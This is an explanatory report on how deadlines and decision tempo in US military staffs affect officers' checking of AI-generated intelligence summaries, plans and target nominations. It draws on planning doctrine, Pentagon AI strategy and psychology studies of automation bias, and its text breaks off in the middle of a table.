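# Time pressure, decision tempo and reliance on AI advice in military staffs

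## How military staffs plan, and where AI advice enters

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, draft plans and prepare decisions for a commander. The commander decides and answers for the result, but the staff does most of the reading, calculating and writing beforehand. Headquarters have begun to hand part of this work to AI systems, which produce intelligence summaries, lists of possible targets, candidate plans and draft orders in minutes or seconds. These are decision-support systems, meaning that they give analysis or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. That person should check the output, but usually faces a deadline and is often under orders to go faster. Researchers have only begun to collect evidence on how well people check the output under these conditions.

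### The seven steps of a plan

The US Army plans by a procedure called the military decision-making process. Its governing text is Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, which the Army announced in 2022 as a manual devoted to planning (U.S. Army, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*). The Army's older *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) covers the same process in working detail. According to Harrell's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), an Army paper on large-scale combat, the process remains the main planning method for divisions.

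The first step is receipt of the mission. An order arrives from the higher headquarters, the staff collects its maps and references, the commander divides up the available time, and a first warning order goes to subordinate units so they can start preparing. The second step is mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the order requires. It lists tasks, constraints, facts and assumptions, and the intelligence section leads an assessment of the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population, on which the rest of the plan depends. The third step is course-of-action development. A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out the mission, and the staff may prepare several for the commander to compare.

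In the fourth step, course-of-action analysis, officers wargame each candidate by talking through it move by move, looking for gaps and writing down what every unit must do and when. They then compare the candidates against agreed criteria (step five), the commander approves one (step six), and the staff writes and distributes the order (step seven). Staffs go back to earlier steps as they learn more.

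Staffs test their own work in steps four to six, and deadlines were already weakening those steps before any AI arrived. Drawing on his time as an observer of training exercises, Pitts (2025) writes in *Planning* that wargames usually take place in the middle of the night and that participants soon answer "no change" to every question about their part of the plan. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, records that units with very little planning time often skip steps. When time is severely limited, doctrine allows the commander to order a single course of action, wargame it mentally and pass it to the staff to refine.

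### One third of the time

A headquarters should keep no more than one third of the time available before an operation and leave at least two thirds to the units below it, which have their own planning and preparation to do. Each level applies the rule to what it receives, so the hours shrink geometrically. If the top headquarters has T hours, the nth headquarters in the chain receives T × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ and keeps a third of that. Starting from 72 hours at a corps:

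| Headquarters | Receives | Keeps for its own planning | Leaves to subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | 72 h | 24 h | 48 h |
| Division | 48 h | 16 h | 32 h |
| Brigade | 32 h | 10 h 40 min | 21 h 20 min |
| Battalion | 21 h 20 min | 7 h 7 min | 14 h 13 min |

The brigade's share is just under eleven hours, but the U.S. Army guide suggests reserving a quarter of that for contingencies, which leaves about eight. As a rule of thumb, the guide allots 30 to 35 per cent of the remaining time to the first two steps, 15 to 20 per cent to developing courses of action, 30 to 35 per cent to analysing, comparing and approving them, and 15 to 20 per cent to producing the order. The brigade therefore has somewhat over two and a half hours to test its plan and about an hour and a half to write the order. Staff would have to fit any comparison of an AI draft with its sources into the same eight hours.

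Real staffs often leave subordinates less time than the table shows. Pitts found that inexperienced staffs "consistently denied" subordinates their two thirds of the planning time, and the smallest units end up short of time. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, writes that junior leaders get four to eight hours for planning in Army schools but may get only one to two after a sudden change of orders.

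Parallel planning eases the time pressure because a subordinate unit that has a warning order can start work before the full order exists. For this reason, the Army guide recommends giving a spoken warning order now over a written one in an hour. However, a mistake in an early warning order can spread to several subordinate plans before anyone corrects it.

### A deadline is not the same as a tempo

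The 72-hour example has one task and one deadline. People are under time pressure when they have less time for a task than they would take without a deadline, so a short deadline on an easy task need not create any, while a two-day deadline on a hard one may. Tempo is the rate at which a whole headquarters completes cycles of observing, planning, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. *Making Good Decisions on Time* (McDonald and Sprang, 2022) quotes the doctrinal definition, which also describes speed and rhythm relative to the enemy's. Reaching a given tempo once is therefore not enough, because the opponent may speed up too.

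In a division at war, Harrell writes, one cell controls the current fight, a second prepares the next one, and a third plans what lies beyond that, all at the same time. The third cell, if properly manned, needs about two days to complete all seven steps, and Harrell calls doing so every day unrealistic. Yet the division issues changes to its orders daily. In the exercises he draws on, divisions tended to squeeze developing and wargaming a plan into one meeting, and the typical schedule moved plans from development to targeting with no wargame in between.

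Staffs hold fewer meetings as operations speed up. Under a scheme set out in a Small Wars Journal article, a division may cut back to two regular briefings during an attack and restore the fuller schedule when it goes over to defence, but it must still produce orders for its subordinates. A staff facing a single deadline can postpone other work or lose a night's sleep to finish a check, but at a sustained tempo the next product is already due, and the officers who would do the checking are writing it.

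### Where AI output enters, and who checks it

AI advice can first enter with the warning order at the end of step one. A brigade staff writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports sending a complete warning order to its battalions within an hour of receiving the mission. An officer from another brigade told Breaking Defense (2026) that this took under half an hour. The first brigade also used an AI tool in mission analysis. It turned documents into a structured draft, which the operations officer brought to the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still had to validate the essential tasks, judge the assumptions and assess the risks.

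Intelligence summaries enter at the second step and continue throughout the operation. In an exercise that another Small Wars Journal article describes, a staff had a model write daily assessments of battle damage and reports on the actions of neighbouring units. The staff fed these summaries back into the system, and by the third day the model was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. The article presents this as the exercise's most significant discovery. Feeding summaries back into the system also makes checking harder, since an officer who doubts the forecast has to trace it through earlier summaries to the original reports, and an error from the first day can be mistaken for established background by the third.

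An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College also used language models for mission analysis. The account in Small Wars Journal rates the models highly for text-heavy tasks and for filling gaps in a staff's expertise, but says human validation is still necessary for realism, graphics and final judgement. That validation is harder when the model is filling a gap, because a staff without an engineer, for example, has nobody well placed to notice engineering errors.

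AI tools that generate whole courses of action are newer. The Army Research Laboratory took one experimental tool, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The U.S. Army says in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* that the tool is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Staffs traditionally test a candidate plan in a wargame, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes another trial at the staff college in which language models were used for that step too. A headquarters that used AI for both steps would have to take care that the wargame still worked as a check on the plan.

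Target nominations come through targeting, a process that runs alongside planning and feeds into the same order. In a simulated campaign called Warfighter Exercise 26-03, the US Army's V Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sensors to identify possible targets. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, likens Maven to a digital spotter. The detailed division plan goes to a targeting working group, the staff meeting that matches weapons and other effects to targets. A commander with the authority to order a strike decides whether to do so.

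Responsibility for checking mostly follows the ordinary division of labour. The chief of staff or executive officer draws up a planning timeline that shows which products are due, who is responsible for each and who receives it. The intelligence officer is therefore responsible for the intelligence estimate, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft, and the commander is responsible for the plan. A second check comes when one cell hands its plan to another. Harrell values this handover because the receiving officers ask about things the plan's makers have stopped noticing, and he says a proper face-to-face briefing takes fifteen minutes. Observers typically see one cell drop files into a folder instead.

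The Army has a stricter standard for writing manuals than for work in the field. Its doctrine director promised that humans would "review every line" of what a language model produces, as Stenson reports in *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, but manual writers do not work under a brigade's eight-hour limit. Having a human reviewer is also not much of a safeguard by itself. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

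### Reliance, bias and aversion

Verification means checking an output against its sources or other evidence, or by redoing the work. Rubber-stamping is formal approval with too little verification to catch an error. The terms for how far a reviewer follows a machine's advice are easier to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose an AI summary places an enemy tank battalion north of a river, and the intelligence officer marks it there on the map. This is reliance, which means acting on a system's output, whether right or wrong. If the battalion is there, the officer has saved time and lost nothing. But suppose the battalion crossed the river during the night, and a drone report showing the crossing is in the officer's message queue. Marking the battalion north of the river is then over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output that the person could have rejected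 with the information at hand. Without the drone report, the map would be just as wrong, but the fault would lie in intelligence collection, not the officer's review.

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, which can lead to over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad guidance, as when a fires officer forwards a nominated target without opening the imagery. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a watch officer ignores a sector where the software has missed a column of vehicles.

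Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a logistics officer might reject a fuel estimate from a tool with a good record and substitute a worse guess. This can be as harmful as trusting automated advice too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

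### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about AI in fast-moving headquarters often combine three claims: that people under time pressure follow advice more, that they accept more wrong advice, and that staffs in working headquarters do either of these things.

The first claim can be true without the second, as an example with invented numbers shows. A system gives an officer 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. With ample time, the officer accepts 70 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, 74 in all. Under a tight deadline, the total rises to 89. If those 89 consist of 85 right and 4 wrong, reliance has grown and the officer is doing better than before. If they consist of 80 right and 9 wrong, reliance has grown by the same amount, but the officer now accepts nine of the ten wrong recommendations instead of four. A researcher who counts only acceptances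 cannot tell these outcomes apart. To establish the second claim, an experimenter has to know which advice was wrong. To call the result over-reliance, the experimenter must also show that the participant had the means to reject that advice.

The third claim needs a different kind of evidence, and Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries actually use AI as limited. They also give reasons to expect officers to differ from the public in either direction. Officers who feel they must decide quickly may delegate more to a machine, even one with known errors, and many lack the technical background to judge its risks. But military education includes practice in high-consequence decisions, and officers have a strong incentive to learn the limits of tools on which their lives may depend. Observing a headquarters from outside does not easily settle the matter. If a log shows that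 a commander approved an order four minutes after it arrived, an observer still can't tell from that entry whether the staff had already spent the morning on the evidence, or whether the order was any good.

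## Why headquarters push for faster decisions

Some of the time pressure in a headquarters comes from a theory of how wars are won. It holds that the side that decides sooner gains more than time, because its opponent ends up reacting to a situation that has already changed. American officers usually trace this theory to John Boyd, an Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. The Pentagon now hopes to gain the same advantage with AI.

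### Boyd's loop

In the 1970s Boyd described a fight as a cycle in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it using experience and expectations. Each action changes the situation, so both sides have to observe again. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, traces this "OODA loop" to Boyd's earlier work on how fighter aircraft manoeuvre, and notes that military writers cite the idea very widely but also debate it.

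Boyd published little, and his argument survives mainly in the briefing slides of Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. He starts with a fighter aircraft that can change manoeuvre abruptly because it gains and loses energy faster than its opponent. He generalises from this that "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, get inside their loop, which means acting again before they have finished responding to the last action. The opponent's picture of the fight is then always out of date, and Boyd expects the opponent to become confused, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others.

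The same slides advise a side to compress its own time and stretch out its adversary's, for example by obscuring what the adversary observes. Faster staff planning does only the first of these.

The loop later became a model for whole headquarters. Price (2023) writes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that it underpins joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. In *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, Price uses the loop to define "decision advantage", a phrase that now appears throughout Pentagon documents. An article in War on the Rocks finds the same ambition earlier, in General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam and imagined a commander aware of the "entire battlefield panorama". It finds the ambition again 30 years later in Admiral William Owens, who hoped information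 technology would lift the fog of war.

### The strategies of 2023 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage". In the foreword, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, promises tools people can use to "make better decisions faster". The strategy divides decision advantage into five outcomes: understanding of the battlespace, adaptive force planning, "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", resilient supply and efficient business operations. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Only the kill chain outcome includes speed, and it also includes precision.

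The Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the same department, was blunter in January 2026. In a memorandum, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders the creation of an "AI-first" force and says that "speed wins". He tells officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", and wants them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, but the term presumably means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

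Much of this concerns how fast the department buys and fields software, not how fast commanders decide. For example, Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and he sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. But parts of the memorandum do affect staff work. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". All seven must report "operational cycle-time metrics" every month. The memorandum does not define that term either, so it could cover how long a staff takes to decide or only how long a project takes to update its software.

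Fast adoption may also weaken checking indirectly. Officers learn from experience where a tool tends to go wrong, and some of that knowledge no longer applies when a new model replaces the old one. Hegseth also lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. If testers find fewer faults before a tool reaches a headquarters, more remain for the officers there to find.

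The services have adopted this priority. According to the Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, the Department of the Air Force's data and AI strategies build on Hegseth's "Speed Wins".

### The case for speed

A plan depends on information about the enemy, which goes out of date while the staff works. If an enemy artillery battery moves every six hours, a headquarters that needs eight hours to plan and deliver a strike will hit an empty field however carefully it checks its work, while one that needs four has a chance of hitting the battery. An opponent who decides sooner can make a whole plan outdated in the same way. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, expects differences in the capability and speed of decision-making to be decisive.

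An opinion article in The Cipher Brief applies this argument to human review. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle still has to wait for a person to decide. If software reduces an hour of analysis to a few seconds and an officer takes ten minutes to approve the result, the cycle can't take less than ten minutes. An adversary who lets the machine decide avoids that delay. The article's best evidence comes from cyber operations. It cites an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure, which shows the average falling below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. A defender who requires a person to approve every repair may lose the network while waiting for approval.

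Air defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome predict the path of an incoming weapon and fire automatically, as White (2026) of the US Army War College notes. People use their judgement beforehand, when they set the conditions for firing. White thinks other military systems are moving the same way, and fears a chain of reactions between nuclear powers like the one in the stock market crash of May 2010. In that crash, trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, faster than anyone could step in.

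The Cipher Brief article limits its argument to situations in which the difference in speed between attacker and defender settles the outcome, and most staff work is not like this. The article excludes planning, intelligence analysis and logistics because people add real value there. But it raises a difficulty that applies to any staff. Having an officer redo the machine's work gives up much of the speed, yet much of the reason for having an officer there disappears if the work isn't redone.

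### What a faster decision is worth

Faster planning shortens an operation only to the extent that planning is what holds it up. In an invented example, a headquarters has a 48-hour cycle and spends 6 hours of it on planning and the rest on moving troops, bringing up ammunition, collecting intelligence and fighting. Halving the planning time would save 3 hours, or about 6 per cent of the cycle, and even instant planning would save only 12.5 per cent. If planning took 16 of the 48 hours, halving it would shorten the cycle by a sixth. In general, if planning takes up a share p of the cycle and a tool makes planning s times faster, the cycle shortens by a share p × (1 − 1/s), which can never be more than p.

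The percentage of time saved can understate the benefit. If an enemy reserve will reach a bridge in 46 hours, a staff that shortens its decision cycle from 48 hours to 45 will finish before the reserve arrives. But the staff has to know about the reserve to judge whether those three hours are worth saving.

Slow analysis sometimes limits the pace of operations. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports the recollections of Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led US Central Command. Kurilla said that around 2010, the difficulty of gathering and analysing enough data to find targets limited the pace of American operations in Afghanistan. Data analytics and later AI removed much of that limit, and the number of possible strikes rose dramatically. Some of the delay then shifted to review, because the military needed more people to check and approve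 the targets.

Correcting a hasty mistake can also take longer than making the right decision slowly would have. If skipping a check saves 3 hours and a wrong order takes 24 hours to undo, skipping the check saves time on average only when it raises the chance of a wrong order by less than 3/24, or 12.5 percentage points. If the mistake takes three days to undo, the limit drops to about 4 points. This calculation counts only time, and some mistakes, such as a strike on the wrong building, cannot be undone.

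The brigade staff that described its training rotation for the Modern War Institute found errors of this kind in its AI output: wrong unit names, map lines in reverse order, invented control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these mistakes before they could do harm. If one of the wrong travel times had gone out in the order, two units might have missed each other at a meeting point, which would have outweighed the hours the staff saved on drafting.

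Acting at the right moment may matter more than acting early. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* warns that a force can go through its own decision loop so fast that it loses touch with what the adversary is doing. This problem is clearest in operations to influence opinion. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 1* points out that how fast people's beliefs and relationships change does not depend on how fast a headquarters works. If a rumour takes days to spread, a staff that revised its message every hour would be changing it before people had reacted.

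Boyd's more careful readers do not think he recommended speed for its own sake. Price cites Frans Osinga, who studied Boyd's thought and warned against reducing it to superior speed in command and control. Price adds that insurgents can hold the initiative at a slow tempo, and that US joint doctrine expects commanders to benefit from a slower pace at times. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest between a side with a faster loop and a side that understands its opponent better. The second side controls the fight for as long as it presses its advantage.

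Boyd treated orientation as the central step of the OODA loop, and an AI summary takes over part of that step. Johnson, in *Automating the OODA*, expects this to blur the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement. A headquarters that gets a wrong picture of the situation sooner has shortened its loop but damaged its orientation, and measuring decision time would show only the gain in speed.

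### Pressure from the enemy and pressure from above

One way to tell where a deadline comes from is to consider what happens if the staff misses it by an hour. The enemy has imposed the deadline if a missile lands or a target drives away, while the headquarters or its superiors have chosen it if a briefing starts late or a monthly figure looks worse. Many deadlines have both sources. The divisions in Harrell's paper change their orders daily partly because the enemy moves daily, though the enemy doesn't require the interval to be 24 hours.

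Boyd's advice complicates the distinction, because a side that raises its tempo chooses the pace in order to impose it on its opponent, but its own officers have to work at that pace too. Their commander could slow down, at some risk of losing the initiative, while the opposing staff has no such choice.

The 2026 strategy creates a good deal of time pressure by choice. Hegseth justifies it by pointing to the enemy, calling military AI a race for the foreseeable future, but he applies it through administrative measures. His officials are to rank AI projects by speed and impact and report monthly. Figures on each system's use and its effect on the mission will be the main basis for funding or dropping it. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources. Commanders would therefore have reasons to use the tools and show short cycle times even if no opponent were any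 faster. Measures of mission impact could take errors into account, but the memorandum includes no measure of how well staffs check what the tools produce.

Decision cycle time is easy to measure, but statistics rarely show the errors that careful officers prevented. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* accepts that AI can speed up planning but warns against relying too much on numbers, citing the "body count" of the Vietnam War. American officials under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which proved a bad guide to who was winning.

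The risk of taking time to check depends on who set the deadline. When the enemy sets it, an hour of verification may mean a lost target or lost lives, so the staff has to do as much checking as it can beforehand. A commander who has set the deadline can move it. Officers who treat every deadline as if the enemy had set it will skip checks they had time for.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of AI in headquarters often argue that faster drafting need not mean hastier decisions, because it leaves officers more time for judgement. The brigade staff writing for the Modern War Institute calls this "cognitive time" and considers it more important than the speed itself. An article in Asia Times predicts that officers will use the hours they now spend on slides and routine estimates to ask "what if" questions about the plan. Kahn also expects users to spend more time on higher-level choices,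 such as compliance with the laws of war, but qualifies this with "in a perfect world".

The opposing view is that a headquarters will spend the saved time on more decisions. Either outcome is possible in an invented example where a staff has 40 officer-hours a day. Each product takes 4 hours to draft and 1 to check, so the staff completes 8 a day. An AI tool then cuts drafting to 1 hour.

| | Products a day | Hours drafting | Hours left for checking | Checking per product |
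|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 8 | 32 | 8 | 1 h |
| With the tool, same output | 8 | 8 | 32 | 4 h |
| With the tool, more output | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 h |
| With the tool, much more output | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 min |

In the last row, officers spend more hours a day checking than before the tool arrived, but each product gets a third as much attention. A headquarters could truthfully report that AI had given its staff more time for review, even though it spent less time reviewing each order before approving it.

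The account of the brigade's rotation gives the most detail on how a staff used the time it saved. The staff produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which kept it within the one-third rule and which the account describes as well above the pace of most brigades. In one case, the plans officer described the operation aloud for 20 minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the order. The plans officer still worked out the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer. The executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan and took them into a meeting. This fits the hopeful view, but the account comes from three members of the staff, including its innovation officer, and has neither a log of hours nor a comparison with a staff that worked without the tools. The staff may have spent some of the saved time sleeping or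 finishing the next product.

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, gives evidence for both sides. He is a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where the staff used language models in real campaign planning. Because a new version of the plan took so little effort, the planners could usefully spend time on judgement. They generated several competing descriptions of the command's purpose, looked for where each one broke down, and finally advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. But Denzel warns that easy revision tempts staffs to keep adding tasks, and that a tidy plan can look ready to brief before anyone has decided what matters most. He has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision.

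Targeting gives the opposing view its clearest support. Lyngaas quotes Kurilla as saying that Central Command built a system to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, which his successor has since used against Iran. Kurilla's remarks show that the command used faster analysis to strike more targets, but not how long reviewers spent on each one. At half an hour of checking per target, a thousand targets would take 500 officer-hours a day, though a command that added enough reviewers could raise its output without cutting the time per target.

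From the Green Notebook's *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* advises a staff officer with two meetings at the same time to record both and let an AI tool summarise them. Doing so may free an hour for thought, or it may remove the main reason to cancel one of the meetings.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give comparable staffs the same scenario, with and without AI tools, and record how officers spend their time, how many products they complete and how many planted errors they catch. If the hopeful view is right, staffs with the tools should spend more time examining each decision and catch more of the errors. If their output rises while the time per decision stays flat or falls, the opposing view is right. The scenario would also have to let commanders set their own deadlines and order extra work, because a staff with a fixed number of orders to write has little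 opportunity to use the time it saves to produce more.

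## Why people check less when time is short

Psychologists began studying how people cope with deadlines long before AI tools reached headquarters. They found that people work faster, look at less information and, if the deadline is tight enough, switch to a simpler way of deciding. Each of these responses can be sensible, but they matter for a staff with AI tools because accepting the tool's answer is one of the simplest ways to decide.

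### How people respond to a deadline

Ben Zur and Breznitz found in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (1981) that people choosing between gambles cope with time pressure by speeding up and by being more selective about what they look at. Hurried participants spent more time on how much they could lose and how likely they were to lose it, while those with more time preferred to look at the possible gains.

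In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) recorded the process in more detail. Sixteen students chose among four gambles whose odds and payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a screen. They opened the boxes with a mouse, so the computer could log what they looked at, in what order and for how long. They opened about 35 boxes per choice with no time limit and about 17 with a 15-second limit. The average look shortened from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds, and the share of looking time spent on the most likely outcome rose from 37 to 40 per cent. The students also moved slightly from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing all four on a single feature.

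When Payne and colleagues gave ten other students 25 seconds, the students again worked faster but showed only weak filtering and no change of method. The researchers suggest that people speed up first, filter if that isn't enough, and change their method only as a last resort. This order is plausible, but there were too few participants to establish it.

Suppose an intelligence officer has to check an AI summary that cites twelve reports. If time is a little short, the officer reads the reports faster. With less time, the officer opens only the two reports about the enemy's reserve. With a minute left, the officer may stop comparing the summary with its sources and judge only whether it looks plausible.

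A simpler method can also work better when time is short. Payne and colleagues simulated ten decision rules on a computer, limiting how many elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, each rule could take. The most thorough rule scores every option on every criterion, weights the scores and adds them up. Accuracy was measured on a scale where random choice scores 0 and this rule, with unlimited steps, scores 1. Under the tightest limit, its accuracy fell as low as 0.2 in one set of problems because it ran out of steps before examining all the options. A rougher rule, which eliminates options that fall short on the most important criterion and then moves to the next criterion, dropped only from 0.69 to 0.56. By the same logic, a hurried staff may do better to compare three courses of action on the main criterion than to analyse the first one fully and never reach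 the third.

Newer work suggests that people change methods less often than this account implies. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, found that time pressure made choices less consistent but only slightly increased the use of simple rules. If a deadline mainly makes officers inconsistent, they will reject some good AI output and accept some bad output, and their overall reliance may not rise.

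### Accepting the answer as a simple rule

The students in these experiments had no adviser. An officer with a decision-support system can use one more rule, which is to do what the system recommends. The officer can see which course of action the system ranks first at a glance, whereas comparing three courses of action on five criteria takes fifteen judgements, which the officer must then weigh.

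The rule of following the system's advice also stays unusually accurate under time pressure, because its accuracy depends on the system and not on how long the officer has. In an invented example, an officer's own analysis is right 95 per cent of the time given an hour and 70 per cent given ten minutes, while the system is right 88 per cent of the time. The officer should trust the analysis when there is an hour and the system when there are ten minutes. An officer can therefore rely on the system more as a deadline shortens without thinking any better of it.

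*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment in which participants without an aid responded correctly to about 84 per cent of events. Those with an aid that was 88 per cent reliable responded correctly to about 89 per cent. Their score was almost the same as the aid's, as one would expect if they mostly followed its advice, though people who caught some of its errors and rejected some of its good advice could reach the same average.

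In the same experiment, participants working without the aid were right 97 per cent of the time on the six events where it erred. A system can be better than its user on average and still fail on cases the user would have found easy. A person deciding whether to trust a system therefore needs to know how its errors overlap with their own, as well as its average accuracy.

### Stopping too close to the advice

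Many officers will read the AI's estimate, look at some of the evidence and adjust, which is less than a full check but more than simple acceptance. Psychologists call the starting value an anchor, and people tend to adjust too little from it. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their answers were skewed towards the number the wheel had shown.

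Lieder and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Each adjustment brings the estimate closer to the truth but takes time, so a person stops once another adjustment no longer seems worth the time. To test this, they asked people whether a bus would leave before or after a suggested time, then asked them to predict when it would leave. Participants moved 37.2 per cent of the way from the suggested time to the right answer when there was no penalty for taking longer, and 28.2 per cent when they lost points for every second. Neither condition had a deadline, so the participants who lost points chose to stop sooner.

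If an AI tool estimates a road march at 60 minutes and the true figure is 100, an officer who adjusts by those percentages will estimate 75 minutes with time to spare and 71 in a hurry. Both estimates are much too low, mostly because the officer started from 60. The bus experiment doesn't show how far a logistics officer would adjust, but it suggests that time pressure worsens an existing problem.

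Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, regard an AI recommendation as an anchor of this kind. A recommendation is often a yes or a no, however, and nobody can move 37 per cent of the way from yes to no. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a model for such cases. A person's odds in favour of "yes" are the product of three ratios, each raised to a power that represents how much weight the person gives it:

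odds = (evidence)^α × (advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

A well-calibrated person has all three powers equal to 1. Suppose such a person has no prior belief either way, the evidence favours "no" by 4 to 1, and a tool that is right three times out of four recommends "yes". The odds of "yes" are then 3/4, and the person correctly rejects the advice. Someone who gives the advice too much weight, with β at 1.5, gets odds of about 1.3 and accepts it. Someone who gives the advice the right weight can make the same mistake by reading too little. If a hurried look makes the evidence count only half as much, with α at 0.5, its ratio shrinks from 4 to 2, the odds of "yes" become 3/2, and the person accepts the advice.

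People can therefore stop early without being especially deferential to machines. Rastogi and colleagues' own experiment is consistent with early stopping, since participants rejected wrong AI predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

### Advice as an input and advice as a trigger

Two officers can accept the same recommendation in different ways, though a log of approvals would look the same for both. One treats it as information to consider alongside the imagery and reports, while the other reacts to it more or less directly.

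Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to distinguish advice that acts as an input from advice that acts as a trigger. Participants played air traffic controllers who had to judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. In the model, evidence builds up separately for "conflict" and "no conflict", and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Advice that acts as an input influences how the person processes what the display shows, while advice that acts as a trigger counts as evidence itself and pushes its own answer towards the threshold, so that answer needs less evidence from the aircraft on the screen.

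How people used the aid depended on how reliable it was. Strickland and colleagues found that participants mainly treated an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time as an adviser. When it was right 95 per cent of the time, they built up evidence directly from its advice, and those who trusted the aid more tended to do this more. Both aids made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the more reliable aid had the larger effect. An earlier model of the same task, in *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, closely fitted the decisions of 24 people, who each made 2,400, some with an aid that was 90 per cent reliable. That model gives a larger role to inhibition, in which the advice holds back the opposing answer.

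Participants who overruled wrong advice also took longer to reach the right answer than they did on matched decisions without an aid. An officer with a deadline may not have that extra time.

An invented example shows how a deadline could make advice trigger a decision. A system labels a vehicle a missile launcher, but the imagery shows that it is a fuel truck. The advice is available at once and adds 0.7 units of evidence a second for "launcher". The imagery takes 3 seconds to open and then adds 1 unit a second for "truck". An officer who requires 10 units before answering chooses "truck" after 13 seconds, because "launcher" would have taken 14.3. If time pressure leads the officer to settle for 5 units, the officer chooses "launcher" after 7.1 seconds, because "truck" would have taken 8. The officer has the same opinion of the system and opens the same image in both cases. Strickland and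 colleagues varied the aid's reliability, so their results support the distinction between the two uses of advice but not this claim about deadlines.

### How long a check is worth

If delay does harm, there is a point beyond which more checking does more harm than it prevents. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how quickly that point can move.

Let p be the probability that an AI product contains an error, and L the loss if the error gets through. Let c be the value of a minute, meaning what the officer could otherwise have achieved in it or the harm a minute's delay does to the operation. Suppose that a check lasting t minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how fast checking works. At k = 0.1, a ten-minute check finds 63 per cent of errors and a twenty-minute check finds 86 per cent, so each further minute finds less than the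 one before.

The expected cost of a check is the time it takes plus the expected loss from errors it misses, or ct + pLe^(−kt). This is lowest when one more minute would save exactly what it costs, which gives a best checking time of

t* = (1/k) · ln(pLk/c), or zero if pLk is at most c.

The quantity pLk is roughly what the first minute of checking is worth. If it is no more than the price of a minute, there is no point in starting. With L = 500 and k = 0.1, the model gives these results:

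| Price of a minute (c) | Believed probability of error (p) | Best checking time | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 9.2 min | 60% |
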